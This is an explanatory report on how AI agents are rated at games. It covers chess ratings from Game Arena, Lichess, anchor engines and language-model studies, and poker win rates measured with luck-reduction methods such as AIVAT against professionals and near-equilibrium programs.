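A worse failure is non-transitivity, in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A, as in rock-paper-scissors. Sanjaya and colleagues looked for it in human chess. They sampled 120,000 Lichess games a month from 2013 to 2020, about 11.5 million in total, though their abstract mentions over a billion. They also added FICS games from 2019. They grouped players into narrow rating bands, averaged the results between each pair of bands, and counted the three-way cycles. In every year and on both servers, cycles were most common between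 ratings of about 1300 and 1700, and rarer among weaker and stronger players. A second measure peaked in the same range. Since most players' ratings also fall there, they suggest that the variety of counter-strategies is one reason people get stuck at that level.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The cycles are between rating bands, not individual players, and neighbouring bands are so evenly matched that chance can decide which comes out ahead. Where two bands had no games against each other, the study used Elo's prediction instead, which cannot produce a cycle. These gaps are most likely at the extremes, where there are few players, so the method may account for part of the peak in the middle.

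Bertrand and colleagues compared individuals instead, using 4.7 million Lichess games in which a player rated at least 2400 faced one rated at least 2200. When they kept only pairs who had met more than 80 times, the main pattern in the results was fully transitive. The main pattern in professional StarCraft, a video game of war strategy, was less transitive, even with a threshold of 200 meetings. The chess finding covers elite players who chose to face each other repeatedly, and the method could miss weaker cycles outside the main pattern. The finding is consistent with Sanjaya and colleagues, who also found few cycles among top players. Neither study shows how often three ordinary club players form a cycle.

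Cycles make ratings depend on who plays whom. Hamilton and colleagues prove that if one number per player cannot reproduce all the pairwise odds, some change in the pairings will change the final ratings. Suppose A scores 75% against B, B scores 75% against C, and C scores 75% against A. The table gives the players' final ratings, with the lowest set to zero.

| Who plays whom | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
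| Everyone, equally often | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A–B and B–C only | 382 | 191 | 0 |
| B–C and C–A only | 0 | 382 | 191 |

Every player plays the same way in each row. For human chess the distortion is probably modest, because ratings predict the results of most games about as well as any other method. It could be larger for an AI agent whose strengths and weaknesses are unlike those of the people in the pool.

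### A leaderboard without people

Game Arena, run by Google DeepMind and the data-science site Kaggle, rates AI models by having them play one another. It began with chess in 2025, and *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) announced the addition of poker and Werewolf. By November 2026 its combined leaderboard covered 39 language models and 147,015 contests in ten games, including chess, poker, bargaining and a word-association game. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works.

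The leaderboard reduces each contest to a win, draw or loss and fits one Bradley-Terry model to all of them. Some games have far more results than others, so it weights each result by one divided by the number of results in its game, which gives every game the same total weight. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 424 points, ahead of Gemini 4 Argon with 361. That gap gives Carbon an expected score of 59% against Argon.

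Two players with nearly equal overall ratings can have very different results in individual games. In the leaderboard's first release, Claude Opus 5 was rated 247 and GPT-5.6 Sol 243. Across checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes, and Lines of Action, Opus 5 won 54 of their 68 games, drew one and lost 13. But it lost all eight of their chess games, and it lost at poker by 118 matches to 82.

A model's rating can also change when the pool of models changes. GPT-5.5 did not change between the first release, with 23 models, and the November release, but its rating fell from 311 to 284, more than sampling error can explain. A simulation by Plomecka and colleagues suggests a possible reason. They removed each model and added it back under a schedule that stopped lopsided pairings sooner. The three strongest models ended up 61 to 71 points below their ratings on the full data. Using expected scores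 instead of sampled results made almost no difference, so chance did not cause the drop. Because no single number fits all ten games, the choice of opponents affected the rating, as Hamilton and colleagues' theorem predicts.

Near-copies of a model can also distort ratings, as *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) explains. If eight copies of B join the three players in the cycle, and everyone plays everyone equally often, A scores 70% overall and C scores 30%. A's rating is then much higher than C's, although C still beats A three times in four. AI companies often release several closely related models, so a pool of only AI models may be especially prone to this distortion.

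None of these numbers shows how a model compares with human players. In a single snapshot, the leaderboard sets the weakest model at zero. To compare releases, Plomecka and colleagues hold the average of 15 unchanged models fixed, so the lowest score in November, GPT-6 Luna's, was 78 rather than zero. If they had set the weakest model at zero again, GPT-5.5 would have appeared to fall by 105 points instead of 27.

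In the separate chess table, Gemini 4 Carbon's rating of 1648 means that it is 1,648 points above Claude Sonnet 4.5, the weakest chess player of the 39, which is set at zero. The number is easy to mistake for a human rating because a decent club player might have a similar one. If Sonnet 4.5 were removed, Claude Opus 4.6 would be set at zero instead, and every other model's rating would drop by about 50 points. Giving any of these models a human rating would require games against opponents whose ratings on the human scale are already known.

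## How is an AI agent given a rating on a human scale?

An agent can earn a human rating by playing people on a server, as any new player does. It can instead play anchors, which are opponents (usually chess engines) whose ratings on the human scale the evaluator treats as known. Anchors are cheaper and always available, but the agent's rating is then only as accurate as theirs. Nearly all published examples come from chess.

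### Rated games against people

On Lichess, an evaluator registers an account with the BOT title and connects the agent to it with free software. They fix the agent's version, settings and time limit, and decide whether to accept challenges from people, bots or both. The server then updates the agent's rating after each game, as it would a person's. Once the rating deviation is small enough, the evaluator reports the rating with the dates, the time limit and the number of games.

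Frisoni and colleagues call this the gold standard because it puts the agent on the same scale as people. But they point out that the people who challenge an unknown bot may not be typical players. Some may experiment in ways they wouldn't against a person, and others may keep coming back to exploit a weakness. A program that always plays the same move in the same position is especially vulnerable, since anyone who beats it once can replay the game.

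A strong agent also runs out of equally strong opponents. When it plays someone 400 points weaker, it should score 91%. Because a win is so likely, the game provides about a third as much information about the agent's rating as a game between equals, and the evaluator needs three times as many games for the same precision.

### Games against anchors

To rate an agent with anchors, the evaluator chooses several engines as the anchors, gives each an assumed human rating, and has the agent play each one equally often as White and Black. The agent's estimated rating is the one at which the Elo formula predicts its actual total score. Suppose the agent scores 14 points in 20 games against an anchor rated 1500 and 9 points in 20 games against one rated 1700, for a total of 23. The estimate is 1657, because at that rating the formula predicts 14.2 and 8.8 points, which also total 23.

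Kolasani and colleagues use this method and give the standard error, which in its simplest form is

*SE = 400 / (ln 10 × √ΣE(1 − E))*

where the sum runs over all the games and *E* is the expected score in each. In the example it is 58 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 1540 to 1770.

This interval accounts only for chance in the game results. If both anchors are 100 points stronger than the evaluator assumed, the agent's rating should be 1757, and playing more games would not reveal the error. Anchor ratings can easily be wrong, because an engine's strength depends on its version, thinking time and hardware, and the human pool may have drifted since someone calibrated the engine. The method also assumes that the agent would get the same results against the anchor as against a person with the same rating.

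### One model, two ratings

The best-known example of these problems comes from *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), by Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They took 10 million Lichess games and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. They then trained a neural network to reproduce these 15.3 billion estimates. The largest version, with 270 million parameters, scores each legal move and plays the one with the highest score. Unlike ordinary engines, it doesn't search ahead.

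In the standard test, the model's Lichess account accepted games from anyone. People rarely play bots, so games against people made up under 4.5% of its total, and its rating was 2299. The researchers then had the same model play only people, and its blitz rating after 174 games was 2895.

The same program's two ratings differ by 596 points. By the Elo formula, a player with the higher rating should score about 97% against a player with the lower one. Chance can't explain the gap, because the standard error of the higher rating would be under 50 points even if the model's human opponents were all 400 points weaker than it was. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three explanations.

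One possible reason the model rated higher against people than against bots is that bots don't resign. The model gives nearly the same top score to every winning move, so in a won position it can keep switching plans until it draws or even loses. A person has often resigned by then. This probably contributed to the gap but is unlikely to explain most of it. To explain the gap, the model would have to score only 50% against opponents it would beat 97% of the time if they resigned. The researchers had also reduced the problem by letting Stockfish choose among the model's top five moves whenever all five had a winning chance above 99%.

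Another explanation is that people and bots on Lichess form two pools with few games between them, so the two sets of ratings may not match. The ratings of other programs support this. Stockfish, given 1.5 seconds per move, had a rating of 2940 in games against bots. *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) puts the median grandmaster's Lichess blitz rating at 2730. If both ratings were on the same scale, a typical grandmaster would score 23% against Stockfish, which is not credible because Stockfish is far stronger than any person. At least for the strongest programs, ratings earned against bots seem to be hundreds of points too low on the human scale.

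Comparing the model with the version of Stockfish that supplied its training data provides a similar check. That version was rated 2713 against bots, lower than the model's 2895 against people. But in a tournament the researchers ran between programs, the model finished 412 points below Stockfish.

The last explanation, which rests on a chess master's informal look at the games, is that the model makes occasional tactical mistakes that bots exploit more often than people do. If so, neither rating is wrong, because the model really is stronger against people than against bots, and no single number describes its strength. An evaluator could distinguish this explanation from the mismatch between pools by entering an engine without the tactical weakness in both pools. A similar gap between that engine's two ratings would suggest that the pools are the cause, and a much smaller gap would suggest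 that the model's mistakes are. Ruoss and colleagues could not make this comparison because they tested only their largest model against people, as the games took so long.

Mismatched player pools seem to me the most likely main cause of the 596-point gap between the model's two ratings. Whatever the cause, "2895 on Lichess" leaves out that the model earned this rating against people, and anyone who uses the model as an anchor has to choose between the two ratings.

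### Rating language models

Large language models have mostly been rated through games against anchors, opponents whose strength on the human scale has already been estimated. Kolasani and colleagues used Dragon, an engine with adjustable skill. Its makers estimated in 2020 that level 1 plays at about 250 on the Chess.com scale and that each further level adds 125 points. The language models always played Black, so the researchers added 35 points to each result. This method gave o3 (low) a rating of 758, compared with an average of 611 for the site's 63 million rated players.

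The results at individual levels don't fit a single rating well. The model scored 71.9% against level 5, which should play at 750, and 3.0% against level 10, which should play at 1375. With the same correction for playing Black, these scores separately imply ratings of about 950 and 805. The overall estimate is only 758, so the model must have done worse against the weakest levels than the Elo formula predicts. Either the levels are not spaced as the engine's makers believed, or something other than chess skill lowered the model's scores. Technical failures may be one cause, since a game in which the model timed out counted as a loss.

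Models have improved a great deal since then. In October 2026, Bhaskar and colleagues at Princeton University estimated Lichess ratings of 2071 for GPT-5.6-Sol and 2201 for Gemini-3.1-Pro. Their own model, QUEEN, reached 2697, close to the median grandmaster's 2730. QUEEN is a specialized chess model that joins a small language model to a nearly superhuman chess network. The researchers trained the combination to explain its moves as well as choose them.

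Each model played four games against each of eight engines, whose assumed ratings ran from 1978 to 2865. If all 32 games had been between equals and none had been drawn, the standard error would be

*400 / (2.303 × √(32 × 0.25)) ≈ 61 points,*

or roughly plus or minus 120 for a 95% interval. The real uncertainty is larger, because many of the games were one-sided. Five of the eight anchors were at least 350 points stronger than GPT-5.6-Sol, so its 20 games against them provided little information. With the actual anchors, the formula gives a standard error of about 90 points for GPT-5.6-Sol and for Gemini-3.1-Pro, and about 83 for QUEEN. Draws would make these figures somewhat smaller. On the other hand, all the games began from one of two standard openings, and if some of them followed similar paths, they provide less information than 32 independent games.

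These errors are large enough to make the main comparisons uncertain. Against these anchors, a rating of 2071 corresponds to about 7.5 points out of 32, and 2201 to about 10. Gemini-3.1-Pro's lead of fewer than three points is weak evidence that it is the better player. QUEEN's rating interval is about 2530 to 2860, so QUEEN could be slightly weaker than the median international master, at 2560, or stronger than most grandmasters. But it is clearly stronger than both general-purpose models.

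A fitting method can produce a rating that the game results don't support. C1-4B, a small language model that another team had trained on chess puzzles, lost all 32 games, yet its listed rating is 514. A player who loses every game has no best-fitting rating, because the fit keeps improving as the rating falls. A player rated 1800 would have about a 5% chance of losing all 32 games, so C1-4B is probably weaker than that, but its rating could be 1500 or 200.

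Halving the standard error takes four times as many games, or 128. Games with GPT-5.6-Sol often cost over $15 each, so this would cost at least $1,900 for a single model. Choosing better anchors is cheaper. The evaluator can use a few games to find the model's approximate level, then play the rest against engines close to that level.

### Weakened engines and graded bots

Full-strength engines are too strong to rate most agents, so evaluators weaken them. Stockfish has skill levels from 0 to 20. Frisoni and colleagues explain that at lower levels the engine looks just as far ahead but deliberately chooses an inferior move more often. Official estimates put level 0 at about 1320, level 1 at 1468, level 5 at 2204 and level 20 at 3200 or more. These estimates come from tournaments between versions of Stockfish, and they change with the hardware, the version and the time limit.

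A weakened engine is a poor substitute for a weak human player because it makes different mistakes. It may defend a difficult position perfectly and then give away a piece for no reason. A human beginner repeatedly overlooks the same kinds of threat, and plays worse when the position is complicated or time is short. An agent that can take a free piece but can't calculate will therefore probably do better against the engine than against people with the same rating. An agent that relies on setting traps will probably do worse, because the engine detects them.

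Playing many games against engines can make a rating look more certain than it is. Junkin and Nathanson (2025), in *Causal Masking on Spatial Data*, trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters on positions for which Stockfish had chosen the best move. They describe its play as grandmaster-level, with an estimated rating of 2630. The estimate comes from 1,000 games against each of Stockfish's levels 0 to 10. Even if only a tenth of those 11,000 games were close, the standard error would be about 10 points. But no person took part, so the comparison with grandmasters depends entirely on the ratings assigned to the Stockfish levels. The opponents' play may also have been unusually similar to the model's training data, since both came from Stockfish.

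Limiting the number of positions an engine examines, as Bhaskar and colleagues did with Stockfish, makes it short-sighted instead of erratic. This may be closer to human weakness, but that needs to be tested. Models of human play, such as Maia, are another option, and one of the eight Princeton anchors was a model of this type.

*BotzoneBench* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a ladder of existing game programs. The programs come from Botzone, a site where programmers enter bots in competitions, and cover eight games, including chess, Reversi, mahjong and poker. Level 0 plays random legal moves. Each higher level usually beats the one below in 70% to 90% of games, a gap of about 150 to 380 Elo points. Where enough bots exist, a level contains up to four, built by different methods, so that an agent can't advance by exploiting the way one bot plays.

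The language model plays 32 games against each bot in games like chess, and 64 in games with hidden cards, where luck matters more. Every model gets the same shuffles and plays each deal from every seat. A model moves up a level when it wins at least half of its decisive games. Because the bots stay the same, Li and colleagues can add a new model without retesting the old ones, and its level doesn't depend on which other models are in the test. The rule gives odd results in games where draws are common, since a model with one win and 31 draws counts as having won 100% of its decisive games.

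The ladder works only where its steps are small enough, and in chess they are too large. Four of the five leading models tested beat the random player but did not win a single game against level 1, the same result as the much smaller Qwen3-32B. The fifth, GPT-5.2, beat level 1 but won no games against level 2. In poker, there are too few strong public bots, and Gemini-3-Pro-Preview beat the best one available.

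A Botzone level is not a human rating, and level 3 in Reversi is not comparable to level 3 in mahjong. The bots could still serve as anchors for a human scale if rated people played against them. This may be the most practical way to build one for games without a large rated server, because people would have to play each bot only once, and the results would apply to every agent tested later.

### Illegal moves, prompts and tools

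A chess site rejects a person's illegal move and lets them try another. Evaluators differ in how they handle illegal moves by language models. In the tests by Frisoni and colleagues, a model loses the game after one illegal move. The Game Arena contest allows three retries. Kolasani and colleagues let a model request a list of legal moves and give it three attempts at each step of the conversation.

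How illegal moves are handled can change a rating considerably. The chess model that Frisoni and colleagues built scored 69.7% against Stockfish's lowest level when illegal moves lost the game, and 78.1% when software restricted it to legal moves, a difference of about 75 Elo points. The effect can be far larger for weaker models. Kolasani and colleagues had language models play an opponent that moved at random. Among models without special training in reasoning, 72% of games on average ended because the model failed to follow the instructions, for example by running out of attempts to make a legal move, so a rating based on such games mostly measures whether the model can operate the software.

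Restricting the agent to legal moves makes the comparison with people online fairer, because the site restricts them in the same way. However, it hides the agent's attempts at illegal moves, which may matter in their own right. An evaluator can report the rating with and without this restriction, or report the rating together with the share of attempted moves that were illegal.

Small changes in how the game is presented can also change a model's score. By default, models in the study by Kolasani and colleagues had to call one tool to see the board and another to list the legal moves. With this setup, o4-mini (low) scored 73.3% against the random player. When the prompt contained the board and the legal moves, so that the model only had to choose a move, it scored 96.7%. By the Elo formula, this difference is about 400 points, though with only 30 games in each condition the true figure could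 be much smaller or larger. Changing only the board notation, from chess symbols to a standard line of text, raised the same model's score to 95% but barely affected Grok 3 Mini (low).

Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, found similar brittleness in models tested on checkmate puzzles. When the models were told how many moves away the checkmate was, the share of legal answers rose from 5.5% to 20.0% for OpenLLaMA but fell from 19.3% to 3.1% for RedPajama, although this information should, if anything, help. Both are general language models of about the same size that learned from the same text.

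Outside help had a much larger effect. Tang connected RedPajama to a chess engine that rejected illegal and inferior moves, explained what was wrong and asked again, up to ten times. The share of positions in which the model gave a legal move rose to 95.3%, and the share in which it found a correct one rose from 1.2% to 21.2%. With ten tries but no feedback from the engine, it found a correct move in only 2.0% of positions. A rating therefore measures the whole system, including the prompt, the number of attempts and any tools, such as an engine that checks the moves.

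### Memorised games

Because the main chess archives are public, many language models were probably trained on many recorded games. An agent might then play well by recalling moves instead of working them out, but in a full game this helps little beyond the early moves. Ruoss and colleagues found that 14.7% of the positions in their test games also occurred in the training data, most of them from the first few moves. In a collection of grandmaster games assembled by Frisoni and colleagues, only 3.5% of games still matched another game after each player had made 15 moves.

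An agent can still get a good start by recalling known openings. The two openings in the Princeton tests are among the most heavily analysed in chess, which may favour a model trained on that analysis. An evaluator can check for this by starting some games from unusual positions. If the agent's rating drops sharply while the anchors still perform as expected against one another, the agent was probably relying on familiar openings.

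Puzzles are easier to prepare for, because Lichess publishes millions of them with solutions. To show that a good puzzle score may mean little, Tang trained KinGPT, a model with 25 million parameters, only on positions and their best moves, nearly all from Lichess puzzles. KinGPT found a correct move in 84.6% of positions from checkmate puzzles. ChessGPT, which is over a hundred times larger and was trained on chess books, games and websites, did so in 27.9%. The test puzzles were excluded from KinGPT's training data, so it had learned patterns that recur across puzzles and was not repeating stored answers.

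Such patterns may not be enough to play a whole game. A version of KinGPT trained only on positions from games between engines solved just 2.2% of the puzzle positions, and most of its answers were illegal. It had about 55,000 training positions instead of 13 million, so the comparison doesn't show whether the kind of data or the amount made the difference. C1-4B provides more direct evidence. Its developers reported that it found the right first move in about half of their puzzles, but it lost all 32 of its games in the Princeton study. An evaluator who wants a playing rating should have the agent play complete games.

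### No common protocol

Frisoni and colleagues reviewed 13 papers on language models that play chess. Only five estimated a rating, and no two of these used the same combination of rating system, opponents and number of games. One team ran 1,000 games against each of six levels of the chess engine Stockfish, while another ran 100 against each of three. Papers also often omitted the hardware, the engine's settings or the formula that linked the results to a human scale, so other researchers couldn't repeat the tests.

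The calculation can also be unclear. Tang notes that ChessLLM's developers, whose model is one of those in the review, updated its rating after each game without disclosing the *K* value. Tang recalculated the rating from the total scores and got 1530, but that is still the rating of a model allowed up to ten tries at each move, which no human tournament permits.

| Model | Rating | Opponents | Games | Source |
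|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind transformer | 2895 | People on Lichess | 174 | Ruoss and colleagues |
| DeepMind transformer | 2299 | Mostly bots on Lichess | 228 | Ruoss and colleagues |
| ChessLLM | 1530 | Stockfish levels 0–2 | 300 | Tang |
| o3 (low) | 758 | Dragon levels 1–5 and 10 | Over 845 | Kolasani and colleagues |
| Llama-based chess model | 2630 | Stockfish levels 0–10 | 11,000 | Junkin and Nathanson |
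| GPT-5.6-Sol | 2071 | Eight engines | 32 | Bhaskar and colleagues |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 2201 | Eight engines | 32 | Bhaskar and colleagues |
| QUEEN | 2697 | Eight engines | 32 | Bhaskar and colleagues |

Only the last three rows of the table share a scale and a method, so the table doesn't show that the DeepMind transformer is 198 points stronger than QUEEN, or that the Llama-based model is 67 points weaker. The 1,313 points between o3 (low) and GPT-5.6-Sol surely reflect real progress, but the two ratings come from different sites, anchors and rules, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Measuring it would require running o3 (low) against the eight Princeton engines, along with some weaker ones, under the same rules.

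## What can poker hand histories establish about an AI player?

Poker players have no public ratings, so evaluators judge their strength by their winnings in big blinds per hundred hands (bb/100). Someone who wins $150 over 1,000 hands with a $2 big blind has won 75 big blinds, or 7.5 bb/100. This makes results comparable across low-stakes and high-stakes games, but luck affects the figure more than skill does until a player has played many hands.

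### How many hands are enough?

Suppose a player's winnings over 100 hands have a standard deviation of 100 big blinds. After *n* hands, the standard error of the player's win rate is

*SE = 100 / √(n/100)*

or 10 bb/100 after 10,000 hands. A player who breaks even in the long run will therefore finish at least 10 bb/100 up or down about a third of the time. Strong professionals win around 5 bb/100, according to Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*. For an edge of that size to equal two standard errors, the standard error must fall to 2.5, which takes 160,000 hands. At 80 hands an hour, that is 2,000 hours at one table.

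The real standard deviation depends on the game. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) reports a measured value of 26 chips per hand in two-player games between programs, with a big blind of 2 chips. That is 13 big blinds per hand, or about 130 per hundred hands, since the standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of hands. At that level, an edge of 5 big blinds per hundred hands takes about 270,000 hands to reach two standard errors. The best large sample of human play is from *Beyond Chance* (Potter van Loon, van den Assem and van Dolder, 2015), which uses purchased records of 76.9 million online hands from 2009 and 2010. Its simulations imply a standard deviation of about 86 big blinds per hundred hands at tables averaging six players, which would reduce the requirement to about 118,000 hands.

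Potter van Loon and colleagues conclude that skill outweighs chance after about 1,500 hands. They compared the best 1% of players with the worst 1%, whose win rates differed by 21 bb/100, and counted skill as outweighing chance if the better player was ahead 75% of the time. Detecting a small difference between good players takes far more hands.

### The spread of human win rates

The same records cover 611,484 accounts. The average account lost 104 bb/100 after the site's commission, called rake. Weighted by hands played, the average loss was only 6.6 bb/100. The two averages differ because people who lose quickly tend to stop, so their very low win rates are based on very few hands. Most accounts (59%) played fewer than 100 hands, while the most active 1% played 58.5% of all hands. Only 32% of accounts made a profit.

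Requiring a minimum number of hands removes the most extreme win rates but leaves a lot of luck in the rest. Potter van Loon and colleagues ranked the 36,570 players who had played at least 1,000 hands in the first six months. Before rake, the top tenth had won 34.7 bb/100 on average and the bottom tenth had lost 37.7. Across all their hands in the next six months, the top tenth won 5.1 bb/100 and the bottom tenth lost 5.9, so most of the original spread was luck.

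Luck in the human win rates can make an agent look worse than it is. Suppose a very long test shows that an agent wins 5 bb/100 against the same players. It would rank only slightly above the middle of the first six months' table, even though the players in the top tenth did no better than that once their luck had evened out. A fair comparison would use the human win rates from the second period, or an estimate of how much win rates vary between players after removing chance.

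### Rankings that luck can produce

Tournaments between language models are usually much shorter than these samples. In PokerBattle.ai, nine models played for five days with blinds of $10 and $20 in play money. SweetSoftPillow's *AI Poker Tournament Results* gives the profits of the top three models over 3,799 hands each.

| Model | Profit | Win rate (bb/100) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | $36,691 | 48 |
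| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $33,641 | 44 |
| Grok | $28,796 | 38 |

With a standard deviation of 100 big blinds per hundred hands, the standard error is about 16 for each of these win rates and about 23 for the difference between two of them, so the order of the three models could easily be luck. Van der Hoeven's *LLMs Sit Down at the Poker Table* describes one hand in which Gemini 2.5 Pro committed 500 big blinds with a pair of queens against o3's pair of aces. Those 500 big blinds were worth $10,000, which is more than the $7,895 gap between o3 and Grok.

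If nine equally good models played a match of this length, the luckiest would finish about 25 bb/100 ahead on average, a profit of $19,000. The top three did better than that, so they were probably stronger than the rest of the table. But much of the money came from one very weak opponent, Llama 4, which entered over 60% of pots and lost its entire $100,000.

*Poker Arena* (Singla, Garg and Singh, 2026) seated seven newer models together for 50 sessions of 20 hands. Claude Opus 4.6 finished $15,730 ahead, about three standard errors above zero based on the spread of its session results. Grok 4 came second with $3,705, only about one standard error above zero, and the next four models were statistically tied. Kimi K2 lost $12,558, more than four standard errors below zero. The data therefore support a claim about the best and worst models, but not a ranking of all seven.

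Organisers can reduce the effect of luck by replaying the same shuffles with the players in different seats. In Vals AI's *Poker Agent* (2025), ten models played ten sets of shuffles, each with ten different seating orders, so that no model benefited for long from a good seat. This was needed because a single game of 100 hands could depend heavily on the seating, and the model that won under one order went out early under another.

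### How AIVAT removes luck

Reusing cards doesn't work with people, who would recognize hands they had already played. AIVAT, which Burch and colleagues introduced, instead estimates how much luck contributed to a player's result in each hand and subtracts that amount. It needs a value function, a formula that estimates how many chips a player can expect to win from any position.

Suppose an agent and its opponent have each put 50 big blinds into the pot and have no chips left. One shared card is still to come, and the agent will win with 80% of the possible cards, so its expected result is 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 50 = +30 big blinds. If a losing card comes, the agent's raw result is −50, which is 80 below the expected result. AIVAT counts that difference as bad luck and adds it back, for an adjusted result of +30. If a winning card comes, the raw result is +50, and AIVAT subtracts 20 for good luck,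 so the adjusted result is again +30.

The method stays unbiased even if the value function is poor. Suppose it wrongly values a win at +20 and a loss at −20, so that its average before the card is +12. The adjusted result is then +42 after a win and −18 after a loss. The two results differ, so some luck remains, but their average is still 0.8 × 42 − 0.2 × 18 = +30. The corrections always average zero because each one compares the value of what happened with the average value of everything that could have happened at that point, weighted by true probability.

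AIVAT makes the same correction for choices by any player whose strategy is known. Good poker programs choose partly at random, so an opponent can be lucky or unlucky in the choices the program makes. The opponent also can't see the program's private cards and would have acted the same way whatever they were, so AIVAT averages the result over all the private cards the program might have held, giving more weight to those that fit its betting.

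In the 2016 experiments, AIVAT reduced the standard deviation from 26 chips to 8.1, which reduces the number of hands needed by about 90%. The 160,000 hands in the first example become 16,000, and the standard error after 10,000 hands falls from 10 bb/100 to about 3.2. The reduction can be larger with a better value function. In a match between a program and people, described in *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2018), the technique reduced the standard deviation by 85%, so the same conclusion took 44 times fewer hands.

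The method helps much less with an archive of people playing one another, because nobody knows the players' strategies and it can correct only for the cards. In the 2016 experiments, that correction reduced the standard deviation by 18%, so about a third fewer hands were needed for the same precision. An evaluator can therefore measure an agent's performance much more precisely than that of the human players in the baseline.

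The value function also creates an opportunity to cheat. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, tuned value functions on the same 10,000 hands they were evaluating. One function showed all 14 players winning about 200 bb/100, even though one player's winnings are another's losses. With other functions, they produced overwhelming statistical evidence both that each player had won and that each had lost. The evaluator must therefore fix the value function before looking at the results.

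### Trials against professionals

Before methods like AIVAT, even a large match could be inconclusive. In 2015 the program Claudico played 80,000 two-player hands against four professionals and lost by more than 9 bb/100, a huge margin in poker. But with a standard deviation of 130 bb/100, the standard error is 4.6, and Burch and colleagues describe the result as on the edge of statistical significance.

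Libratus, from Carnegie Mellon University, settled the question for two-player no-limit hold'em in January 2017. Over 20 days, it played 120,000 hands against four specialists in two-player poker, who competed for a $200,000 prize pool. It won by 14.7 bb/100, which is nearly four standard errors if the standard deviation is again 130. DeepStack had played a pool of professionals a few weeks earlier, and its developers used AIVAT to obtain significant results against individual players after only a few hours of play with each.

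Pluribus followed in 2019, playing at six-player tables. In the main trial, 13 professionals took turns filling the other five seats for 10,000 hands, with $50,000 in prizes to encourage them to play well. Kim and Sandholm note that Pluribus lost chips overall. Its win rate after correction for luck was 4.8 bb/100, with a standard error of 2.5. The raw loss isn't surprising, since a player with that edge and a standard deviation of 100 bb/100 would lose chips over 10,000 hands nearly a third of the time. The corrected result is just under two standard errors above zero, which is enough for statistical significance in a one-sided test but weaker than the evidence for Libratus.

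Trials like these are so expensive that recent evaluators have mostly replaced the people with a program.

### Language models against a near-equilibrium program

In March 2026, the poker-training company GTO Wizard published a benchmark that uses the company's own program as the opponent. Like the solvers that people study with, the program plays close to an equilibrium strategy. It had earlier beaten Slumbot, the winner of the last annual computer poker competition, by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands over 150,000 hands.

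Each language model plays 5,000 two-player hands, and both players start every hand with 200 big blinds. The model receives a text description of the cards and the betting, and replies with an action, an amount and a short explanation. It has no calculator or poker software. AIVAT corrects the results. Without this correction, the same precision would have taken about ten times as many hands, and GPT-5.4's hands already cost $1,915.

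| Player | Raw result (bb/100) | Corrected for luck | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra high reasoning | −26.3 | −16.0 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high reasoning | +29.1 | −17.8 | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +20.9 | −20.4 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.4 | −30.8 | 2.3 |
| Grok 4, high reasoning | −85.7 | −60.0 | 7.7 |
| A program that folds whenever it can | −63.1 | −64.6 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4 | −173.1 | −136.2 | 13.1 |

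Two of these models beat the program on raw winnings, but after correction every model loses, and the top three are too close to rank. Progress has still been fast, since GPT-4 lost more than twice as much as it would have by folding whenever it could.

Some of the losses come from misreading the cards. GPT-5.3 misread the suits in about 2% of its hands, for example by treating two cards of different suits as the same suit. A model that does this may then follow advice that is sound for a different hand. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players* (2026) reports similar factual errors. It also finds that models rely on rules of thumb and don't always act on their own correct explanations.

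*PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) tested newer models against the same program. GPT-5.5 lost 13.2 bb/100 with an ordinary prompt. The loss fell to 5.7, with a standard error of 2.1, when software described the situation correctly, supplied relevant advice from expert players and limited the model to reasonable actions. The software also lost 13.2 bb/100 when it played without a language model and took the first action it allowed. Much of the skill in the combined system therefore came from the experts who wrote the rules.

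It is less clear what these losses mean for play against people. Provost and colleagues write that models are approaching the level of human professionals, but the benchmark has no human results. The 5 bb/100 that a strong professional wins comes from playing other people, so it can't serve as the baseline here. A professional would probably lose to this program too. The four specialists lost 14.7 bb/100 to Libratus in a similar format, close to what GPT-5.3 lost here, so a loss of 16 bb/100 to a near-equilibrium program is not by itself evidence of play below human level. The similar losses also don't show that GPT-5.3 plays as well as the specialists, because the two programs differ and the specialists had weeks to look for weaknesses. A few professionals playing 5,000 hands each under the same rules would provide the missing baseline.

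### Equilibrium play and profit from people

A near-equilibrium opponent also fails to exploit some weaknesses. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to choose each option a third of the time. Someone who always plays rock breaks even on average against this strategy, but loses every round to a person who notices the pattern. Provost and colleagues call this a frequency mistake, meaning that the player takes a reasonable action too often or too rarely. Their benchmark detects only actions that lose chips directly against the program. They found that language models mix their actions too little, and they expect the models to be highly exploitable. A model could therefore lose more against a person who studied it.

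The reverse can also happen, because equilibrium play doesn't try to exploit opponents' mistakes. Suppose the pot contains 10 big blinds on the last round and a player with a worthless hand bets 10 more as a bluff. The bluff gains 10 if the opponent folds and loses 10 if the opponent calls, so it breaks even when opponents fold half the time. If the people at some site fold only 40% of the time, each bluff loses 2 big blinds on average, and an agent that never bluffs in this spot earns more from them than an equilibrium player does. If they fold 60% of the time, each bluff earns 2 on average and the agent should bluff more. Against an opponent who folds exactly half the time, all these agents get the same result on average.

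"Good at poker" can mean close to equilibrium or profitable against a particular group of people, and one agent can be better than another by the first standard and worse by the second. Li (2026) built an agent that moves between cautious and exploitative play depending on its opponent. It didn't beat the poker program Slumbot, but it won more from weak programs than Slumbot did. Because all these opponents were programs, the result doesn't show how the agent would do against people.

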